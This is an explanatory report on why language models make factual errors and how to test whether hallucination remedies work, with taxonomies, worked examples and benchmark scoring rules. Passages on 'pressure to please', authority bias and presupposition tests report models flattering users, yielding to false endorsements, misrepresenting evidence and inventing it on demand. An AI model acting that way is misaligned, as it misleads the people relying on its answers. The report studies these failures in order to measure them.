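# Factual errors that remain in large language models after mitigation, and how to test whether a method removes them

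## Factual errors in language models and the four usual remedies

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of what they write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. A *factual error* is any false statement a model makes about the world, whatever the cause. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement made with no sign of doubt, so a wrong answer with a clear warning is a factual error but not a hallucination.

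Developers have four usual remedies for factual errors: making the model larger or letting it reason for longer, giving it search, checking models against one another, and tuning the model on judgements of which answers are better. All four can reduce the number of errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which over 100 independent experts surveyed evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current techniques reduce failures such as fabricated information, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. A *residual error* is an error that remains after applying a given method.

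### How a model comes to write a falsehood

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they train it on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, for weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to bring its predictions closer to the words that follow in the text. In *post-training*, they refine the model with further training on chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

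At each step, the trained model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", it gives Canberra 70 per cent, Sydney 20 per cent and other words the rest. The software draws one word at random in those proportions, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text and runs the model again. About one run in five will produce "Sydney", in a sentence that is just as grammatical. An operator can reduce the randomness until the software always picks the most likely word. This makes the answers more repeatable, but for some questions the most likely word is wrong, and the model will then give the same false answer every time.

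For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces factual errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to approximate examples of fluent language without labels marking sentences as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. Kalai and colleagues, whose research the post describes, proved that such errors arise in a pretrained model even if its training text contains no errors. They also derived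 a rough floor for the error rate. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. Post-training removes some of these errors but not all, partly because common tests score a lucky guess higher than a blank answer.

### True of the world, or faithful to a document

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. A *closed-book test* allows it to use only this knowledge. Much real use is open-book, meaning that the model is supposed to answer from a document it is given, such as a contract the user pastes in or a web page the system fetches. Its answer can then be false about the world, unfaithful to the document, or both.

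*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, illustrates the difference between faithfulness to a source and truth with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the true answer, "Paris", would be unfaithful to the document, which supports the false answer "Mars". The same conflict occurs outside test sets. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, followed an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) discusses this case.

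Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call hallucinations. Bang and colleagues use the term only for output that conflicts with the training text or the supplied document. They give the hypothetical example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris Games which city hosted the latest Summer Games, the model answers Tokyo. That answer is a factual error, but under their definition it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training text.

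The definition of hallucination determines what a test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. Two developers can both report that they halved hallucinations but have measured different things. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of geographic questions, notes that checking answers only against real-world facts does not show whether a model used the supplied text or ignored it and happened to be right. Earlier work cited in the study found models repeating a wrong answer from their weights despite being given a correct document, and also repeating false information from a document.

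### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which is called *abstention*. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no factual errors but would be useless, so an error rate means little without the coverage.

OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

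| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 1 | 52 |
| Right answers | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 26 |
| Coverage | 99% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |

The newer model gave almost two thirds fewer wrong answers than the older one, but it also gave slightly fewer right answers. Nearly the whole drop in errors matches the rise in abstentions. This is a real improvement for users who would rather have no answer than a false one, but it is different from learning the facts. More than half of the answers that the newer model did give were still wrong.

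Sensible abstention depends on *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in 100 are correct. Calibration does not require much knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how far to rely on it.

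### The four remedies

The oldest remedy is to train a larger model on more text, so that it can store more facts and pick up subtler patterns. More recently, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

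*Retrieval augmentation* means finding documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. It is the obvious remedy for facts that are recent or too rare for the model to have learned. It also brings in any flaws in the documents, and Shao lists conflicting and deliberately planted sources among the method's problems.

Agreement among models involves asking several models the same question, or one model several times, and keeping the answer that recurs. In some versions the models also criticise one another's drafts. In the birthday case, three attempts gave three different dates, and the disagreement showed that at least two were wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that use inconsistency to detect or reduce hallucinations. The method relies on wrong answers differing from one another. If errors are *correlated*, meaning that different models or repeated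 runs fail on the same questions more often than would happen by chance, the models may agree on a wrong answer.

*Preference optimisation* trains a model to favour the better of two or more answers, as judged by people, another model or a fact-checker. One form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. Another is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Kalai and colleagues list both among techniques that earlier work has shown to reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The results depend heavily on the judge, because a judge that cannot check a claim may prefer it for sounding right.

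### The last 8 errors

Suppose a firm asks its assistant 100 questions and gets 20 wrong answers. It applies one of the four methods, repeats the test and gets 8 wrong answers. The remaining errors could be the same kind as before, only fewer, or a kind that the method cannot fix.

Suppose the method is search, and it cuts the number of errors from 20 to 8. This 60 per cent reduction could come about in two ways. All 20 errors may have come from facts missing from the model's weights, with search finding the right page for 12 of them and missing it for 8. A better index might then bring the 8 down to 4, and later to 1. Or only 12 errors may have come from missing facts, while in 5 of the others the page that search finds is itself wrong, and in 3 the model misreads a correct page. The firm could then improve its index for years and still have 8 wrong answers.

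The same totals could also arise in other ways. The assistant may now decline to answer the 12 questions and answer no more questions correctly than before. Or search may have corrected 15 old errors and introduced 3 new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what happened to each question.

Tay, who heads data services at the Singapore Management University library, tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and reviewed the existing literature. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code instead of the model. They still make small metadata errors, which come from the underlying index, and cite real papers for claims that those papers do not support. An error about a source's identity, whether a wrong detail or a nonexistent paper, is a *reference failure*. Verification by code has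 nearly eliminated nonexistent papers, the worst of these failures. Citing a source that does not support the claim is a *content-grounding failure*, and checking more carefully that papers exist will never remove it.

### Invented cases in court

The same two failures appear in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public tracker of such incidents, which Damien Charlotin has compiled since 2025. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out cases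 where this was only alleged.

The tracker listed 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It had listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 in December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The vendor Vaquill found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026, about two thirds, were from the US. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

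The total can only grow, so the quarterly figures are more informative, and they have been falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The tracker's author attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall is probably due to delay. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier cases, yet the list held only 690 in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of that month can hardly account for the other 254, so it seems that many cases were added to the list late and that the figures for recent quarters will still rise. But lawyers' use of AI has grown, so even a flat count would suggest fewer errors per filing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms used AI at work,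 up from 80 per cent a year before.

This evidence does not show which errors are going away. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, runs a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million real ones, and a lawyer who uses it can catch most invented cases in minutes. Someone still has to read the cases to catch a real one cited for a point it does not support. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, the most famous example of invented citations, lists ten items of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law, and a citation lookup would have missed those seven.

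Anyone judging a claimed reduction in errors should therefore first sort the errors by cause, then choose a test and a scoring rule that distinguish those causes. The next steps are to measure the errors that remain after each of the four methods and to decide when the model should decline to answer. Comparing the methods and judging whether a reduction is partial or complete come last because they depend on all of these results.

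## Sorting errors by cause

An overall error rate may not show which kinds of error remain, as with the firm's last 8 errors. In the *HalluLens* tests, Bang and colleagues gave 13 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which most developers presumably train on, and also asked about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species. GPT-4o answered 53 per cent of the Wikipedia questions correctly, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 9 per cent. But GPT-4o treated the invented things as real 42 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13 per cent. The small model often declined to answer, and refused 83 per cent of the Wikipedia questions too. Teaching GPT-4o every fact in Wikipedia would probably do little to stop it treating invented animals as real.

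Depending on their purpose, researchers sort errors by comparing the model's answer with a document, real-world facts, the training text, or the model's other answers to the same question.

### Comparing an answer with a document, the world or the training text

The oldest scheme comes from summarisation and translation, where the model always has a source text. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a passage says the Nile begins in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, a summary that says it begins in a mountain range contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that crocodiles live in the river contains an extrinsic one, even though the addition is true. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore distinguishes *faithfulness* to the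 source from *factuality*, or truth about the world. It notes that some earlier researchers treated the source as the facts, which removes the distinction.

The scheme works well when the user supplies a document. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, examined 100 unsupported statements in news summaries by the better models they tested. In 83, the model had garbled something in the article, and in the other 17 it had added something from outside it. Better search would not have prevented the 83 errors, because the model already had the article.

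Because most questions to a chatbot come without a document, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) uses factuality and faithfulness as its two main classes of error. Factuality errors include contradictions of known facts (Edison developed the telephone) and fabrications (building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger"). Faithfulness errors include departures from a supplied text, ignored instructions, and broken logic, as when a model reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. This division helps a tester choose what to check an answer against, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, because the same error can have different causes. A model that credits Edison with the telephone may never have learned about Bell, may have failed to recall him, or may have copied the mistake from a web page.

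Bang and colleagues object that Huang's scheme mixes hallucinations with factual errors. In their scheme, an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input, and an extrinsic one conflicts with the training text. They trace hallucinations to limited knowledge, noisy or contradictory material, and errors of the model. For developers, this separates faults in the material from faults in how the model learned. The scheme is difficult for outsiders to apply because few of them can see the training text.

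Ravichander and colleagues tried to look anyway. They searched large text collections for the facts that models had got wrong, using public web text as a stand-in where the developer had not disclosed its data. The causes differed from task to task:

- When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the text.
- When models invented software packages, between 38 and 72 per cent of the invented names did appear in the text, for instance as a file in somebody's own project.
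- When models described meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably made the meetings up.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort errors by the stage at which they arise. They list ten causes: three in the data (such as conflicting statements), three in training (such as poorly chosen examples in post-training) and four in use (such as contradictory prompts). Each cause has a trigger and a typical result. For example, a question that goes beyond the training data can produce a confident population figure for Atlantis.

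Such a list helps a developer decide which team should act. A firm that rents a model can do little about the six causes in data and training. The list is also hard to apply to a single error, because a wrong population figure looks the same whichever stage produced it. Lamba and colleagues accept that the stages overlap.

### Asking the same question again

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler division of errors, taken from earlier work on ChatGPT: the model never learned the fact, learned it but cannot recall it, or recalls the facts but combines them wrongly. One wrong answer is not enough to identify the cause, but asking again in a different way sometimes reveals it.

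In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times. If a model never gave the right answer, they attributed the error to ignorance. If it was right every time, they asked again in a changed setting, for instance by adding typing errors or showing the model wrong answers to other questions. The models then gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 per cent of the questions they had got right all six times.

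Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of these errors, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the errors due to ignorance. The study left out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, bring those questions in. Their *re-elicitation test* starts from a question that the model has failed to answer correctly. The tester asks it again under many conditions, changing the wording, the instruction (such as "Return a concise answer only") and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the software picks words. None of the changes may add information or hints. The question then gets one of three labels:

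- *Semantic illusion*: at least one condition produces the right answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no condition produces the right answer, and at least one produces a refusal or an openly doubtful reply.
- *Confabulation*: every condition produces a wrong answer stated without doubt.

This scheme counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychological experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. A confabulating model may give different false answers to the same question. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would therefore count as confabulations, provided that no other wording of the question produced the right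 date or an admission of doubt.

The full grid has 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, but Kim and colleagues found that a tester can use a much smaller one. With about ten paraphrases, the labels agreed with those from the full pool at a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Decoding settings had little effect on the labels. Across settings, Llama's replies had identical wording only 34 per cent of the time, but their labels matched 85 per cent of the time.

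The recommended procedure is therefore to write about ten paraphrases of each failed question, run them at low or zero randomness, and plot how the labels change as paraphrases are added. If the labels are still changing at ten, more are needed. Only failed questions need paraphrases, so a test with 200 errors requires about 2,000 extra calls to the model.

A confabulation label is always provisional, because another paraphrase might produce the right answer. The error would then be relabeled a semantic illusion. Further paraphrases can't reverse that change, because the tester has already seen a right answer. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper bound on the rate of inaccessible knowledge, meaning facts that the model would not state correctly under any rewording.

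The bound holds only if one right answer proves access, but a model can also get one right answer by luck. Kim and colleagues report that, for the typical semantic illusion, Gemma gave the right answer under only 17 per cent of paraphrases and Llama under 13 per cent. A model guessing birthdays at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting the right date at least once in ten tries, and about a 70 per cent chance in 450, the number of combinations in the full grid with three instructions. On yes-or-no questions, even ten random guesses would almost always include a right one. The test is safest when the questions have many possible answers and the model is run only a few times, with little randomness.

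### What the test found

Kim and colleagues ran the test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the errors, 36 per cent were confabulations, 62 per cent were semantic illusions and 2 per cent expressed uncertainty.

They then added an instruction that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 per cent. A single doubtful reply under any condition is enough for the uncertainty label, so the model may still have given a confident false answer to the question as first asked. The result shows that the model can usually express doubt if a prompt invites it, but not that users would see nine times fewer confabulations.

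The study also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some act while the model is writing, some check the finished answer, and three bring in external knowledge. The external-knowledge methods corrected about 20 per cent of the confabulations they detected, and the other two groups corrected almost none. The methods also corrected a smaller share of confabulations than of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that correction depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

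Error-detection methods that look for doubtful wording did worst on confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that read the model's internal activity did better, but most commercial services do not give access to it.

An error is labelled a confabulation when nothing the tester tried has corrected it, so methods may seem to fail on confabulations by definition. Kim and colleagues answer most of this objection by pointing out that the methods were given only the original question, never the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. Still, a model that sometimes answers a question correctly was closer to the right answer from the start, so almost any intervention should correct more semantic illusions than confabulations.

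The larger limit is that the split of 36 to 62 comes from two models that are tiny by late-2026 standards, tested on a filtered pool of questions with short, unambiguous answers. Today's leading models store far more facts, and their split could be quite different.

### A worked example with 1,000 errors

Kim and colleagues report averages for seven methods that use uncertainty to find errors. Without the invitation to say "I don't know", the methods detected 65.8 per cent of confabulations and corrected 3.9 per cent of those they detected. On average, they therefore corrected about 9 of the 360 confabulations (360 × 0.658 × 0.039). They detected 64.4 per cent of semantic illusions and corrected 29.5 per cent of those.

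| | Errors before | Detected | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 360 | 237 | 9 | 351 |
| Semantic illusions | 620 | 399 | 118 | 502 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 20 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 651 | 127 | 873 |

The methods reduced errors by 13 per cent overall, but they removed 19 per cent of the semantic illusions and less than 3 per cent of the confabulations. They detected almost the same share of each type, so nearly all of the difference arose at the correction step. A better detector alone would therefore leave most confabulations in place.

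The single number also depends on the mix of errors in the test. If 800 of the 1,000 errors were confabulations and 200 were semantic illusions, the same detection and correction rates would remove about 59 errors, a reduction of 6 per cent. The same method would seem half as good. A vendor could also double its result by choosing questions that its model half knows.

The figures in the table are only illustrative and may not match any actual method. Multiplying two averages does not give the average result, and the seven methods varied widely. They missed an average of 34 per cent of confabulations, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

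Few published studies allow even this rough calculation. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined a hallucination as a confident error, while 40 per cent counted any factual error, 21 per cent counted unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 per cent counted inconsistency within a response. Fifteen per cent of the papers passed the audit's filters and concluded that the model needed new knowledge. About three quarters of those had not checked whether rewording the question would fix the error.

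The researchers seem to be aware of the problem. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

Studies also define "confabulation" differently, so comparing them requires checking what each one means by it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper about a well-known detection method, uses the word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run, as when a model sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion. The paper excludes answers that are consistently wrong because of a common misconception, which Kim and colleagues would usually call confabulations. A high detection rate for "confabulations" can therefore refer to arbitrary errors in one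 study and consistent errors in another.

### Causes, signs and remedies

The re-elicitation test covers only questions answered from the model's weights. It also cannot distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned but that no rewording gets it to state. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates the two by giving the model the passage that leads up to the fact and letting it continue. The table below adds the result of this test to the other signs and includes errors that involve documents, reasoning and the user.

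| Cause | Sign that reveals it | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | Wrong under every rewording, and when continuing a passage that leads up to the fact | Search; training on more text |
| Fact learned but not recalled | Right under some rewording, or when continuing such a passage | Longer reasoning; rewording; comparing repeated answers |
| Fact outdated | The answer was right at an earlier date | Search that takes account of dates |
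| False premise in the question | Right when asked about the premise alone | Checking the premise before answering |
| False source | Right without the document, wrong with it, and the document contains the error | Better sources; comparing several sources |
| Source misread | The document is right and the answer departs from it | Checking each sentence against the document; a more capable model |
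| Reasoning slip | Right on each fact separately, wrong in the conclusion | Longer reasoning; a calculator; checking each step |
| Pressure to please | Right when asked neutrally, wrong once the user states a view | Preference optimisation with a judge that checks facts |

The order that uses the fewest model calls starts with checking whether the answer was once true and whether the document supports it, since neither check requires another call. The tester can then remove the document, ask the question neutrally, ask about each premise and fact separately, and run the paraphrases last. A team that writes its own questions can design each one to test for a particular cause. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) does this with separate question sets for factual gaps, outdated knowledge and values missing from a supplied document.

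A method that corrects some errors can introduce others. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that do better on questions with false premises tend to do worse on ordinary questions, because their fact-checking step also rejects true premises. A test made up mostly of trick questions would hide this loss of accuracy.

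False sources and pressure to please cause similar-looking errors, because in both cases the model gives up a right answer after somebody endorses a wrong one. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, give good reason to treat them as separate causes. They added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source", and in seven of eight models this turned between 45 and 88 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. They also attributed the same wrong answers to a user who claimed expertise.

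In three open models, they then suppressed the pattern of internal activity linked to each kind of endorsement. In one of them, Qwen3.5, suppressing the source pattern cut agreement with false sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with users by only 17. Suppressing the user pattern cut agreement with false sources by 11 points and agreement with users by 42. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it almost as easy to mislead with an inaccurate web page.

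### Errors that fit two rows

Many errors show more than one sign. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of training text that includes both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya. If the model answers "Kenya", it has failed to recall a fact it learned and has also absorbed a false source. Because that source is in the training data, the tester can't remove it when asking the question, so the sign in the table will not appear. If the model gives the same false answer under every rewording, a copied misconception is a likely explanation, and the tester should search the web for the exact claim before concluding that the model lacks the fact.

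Errors caused by false premises overlap with errors caused by missing facts. The table's sign for false premises works only if the model can recognise a false premise when asked about it directly, and often it can't. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on real questions from an online forum. When asked directly whether each question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to questions with a false premise. Telling a model to check the premise first won't help much if it would approve the premise anyway. The model would need the missing fact, for instance from search.

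One answer can fall under three rows. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, presented true and false claims to models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. Reasoning models left between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged overall, and between 37 and 70 per cent when the user demanded an article.

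The researchers read 240 failures by two of the models. In 43 per cent, the model had selected or misrepresented evidence to suit the claim. In about 12 per cent it had made evidence up, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. Small mistakes early in the reasoning also led to confident conclusions. Such an answer involves a false premise, a reasoning error and pressure to please, and the five wordings help to separate these causes. If a model rejects the claim when asked neutrally but supports it on demand, the error comes from pressure. If it accepts the claim even in the neutral version, the error has some other cause.

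When an error shows signs of two causes, the tester should record both, then remove them one at a time and then together. Suppose in 20 errors the model read an outdated page from a search engine and the user insisted on the wrong answer. Replacing the page corrects 8 of them. Restoring the outdated page and asking neutrally corrects 5 others, and doing both corrects 17. Four errors therefore need both remedies, and three have a cause the tester has not yet found. A firm that blamed all 20 on its search engine would expect a better one to correct all of them, when it could correct at most 8.

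## Choosing a benchmark and a scoring rule

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a fixed method for marking the answers. The firm that still had 8 wrong answers after adding search needs a benchmark that can reveal their cause. Closed-book questions would expose facts missing from the model's weights, but not whether the model misreads correct pages, so the choice of questions depends on the suspected cause. The choice of scoring rule is separate. It depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and it can change which model scores best.

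### Short closed-book questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA set the pattern for this kind of test. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They collected 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time, and looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. A grading model compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When SimpleQA launched, GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly.

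Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and a lopsided mix of subjects. Their *SimpleQA Verified* is a corrected selection of 1,000 of its questions.

AA-Omniscience is a harder test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

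The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then gives each response one of four labels. For a question about the heat content of coke whose answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and admitting to not knowing as not attempted. A firm whose prompt doesn't include the instruction about confidence may see more wrong answers than it would expect from the published scores.

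Short questions are easy to mark, but they cover only facts that fit in a few words. Jackson and colleagues ran the full set only once, because total scores for a sample of models hardly changed over ten repetitions. Individual answers can still change from run to run even when the total is steady.

### Four scoring rules, four rankings

Suppose a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and abstains *a* times. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

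- *Accuracy* is *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers.
- *Net score* is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). It gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and ignores the rest.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard for the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Wrong answers therefore made up 12 of the 21 responses that were not correct, a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent.

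Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent at high reasoning effort. The model therefore gives 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 11 per cent of the 42 it doesn't answer correctly. The same article includes the figures needed to work out the table rows for two more models. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

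| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Partial or no answer | 9 | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |

Ranking the models by hallucination rate exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Fable ranks first and Carbon second by net score, while Argon gives the fewest wrong answers and Opus the most. Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. Hallucination rate in this sense does not measure how often users will meet a falsehood. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13 per cent of the answers Fable gives are wrong, compared with 7 per cent for Carbon and 4 per cent for Argon.

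In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. That may suit a quiz, but a wrong drug dose could easily outweigh ten right ones. On these figures, Fable is the best choice until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about three correct answers. Carbon is best from there to about four, and Argon beyond that. A firm should set the penalty before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that favours the model it already has.

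The rules also differ in how much they reward guessing. Accuracy rewards any guess that has a chance of being right, while the net score rewards a guess only if it is more likely right than wrong. SimpleQA's original summary score, F, falls between the two. It is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so a guess raises it if the chance of being right exceeds half the current score.

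The two OpenAI models from the introduction show the effect. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 24 right and 75 wrong answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 right and 26 wrong. The older model scores 2 points higher on accuracy, but the newer one scores about 6 points higher on F, at 30 to 24, and 47 points higher on net score. With an F of 30, the newer model could still raise its F by making any guess with more than a 15 per cent chance of being right. In other tests, the model is told in advance how confident it should be before answering.

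Abstention can distort rankings even under a rule that penalises errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that answered nothing would get a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Ranking by hallucination rate is even more vulnerable, because a low rate does not mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8 per cent. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis ranked the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1 per cent.

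The accuracy and hallucination rate must also come from the same setting. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 11 per cent at high effort. Pairing the 4 per cent with the 58 per cent accuracy would describe a system that nobody has tested. However, because the hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, at most about 4 in 100 of all responses at medium effort can be wrong answers, whatever the accuracy.

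### Checking long answers claim by claim

Most users want more than a date or a name. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't separate the true claims from the false ones.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each biography a model writes into short statements that each carry one piece of information, then scores the biography by the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent. However, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts against the model, and a model can raise its score by saying very little.

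*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFE, a checker that uses a language model to run Google searches for each claim. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76, so the human labels were not a perfect standard either.

They also changed the score to reward detail. The tester chooses a number *K* of true claims that a good answer should contain. *Precision* is the share of claims that are true, *recall* is the number of true claims divided by *K*, capped at 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. If *K* is 64, an answer with 19 true claims and 1 false one has 95 per cent precision and 30 per cent recall, for a score of 45. An answer with 60 true claims and 10 false ones has 86 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall,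 for a score of 90. The second answer scores twice as high despite containing ten times as many false claims. That may be fair for a student exploring a topic, but a pharmacist would probably want precision reported separately.

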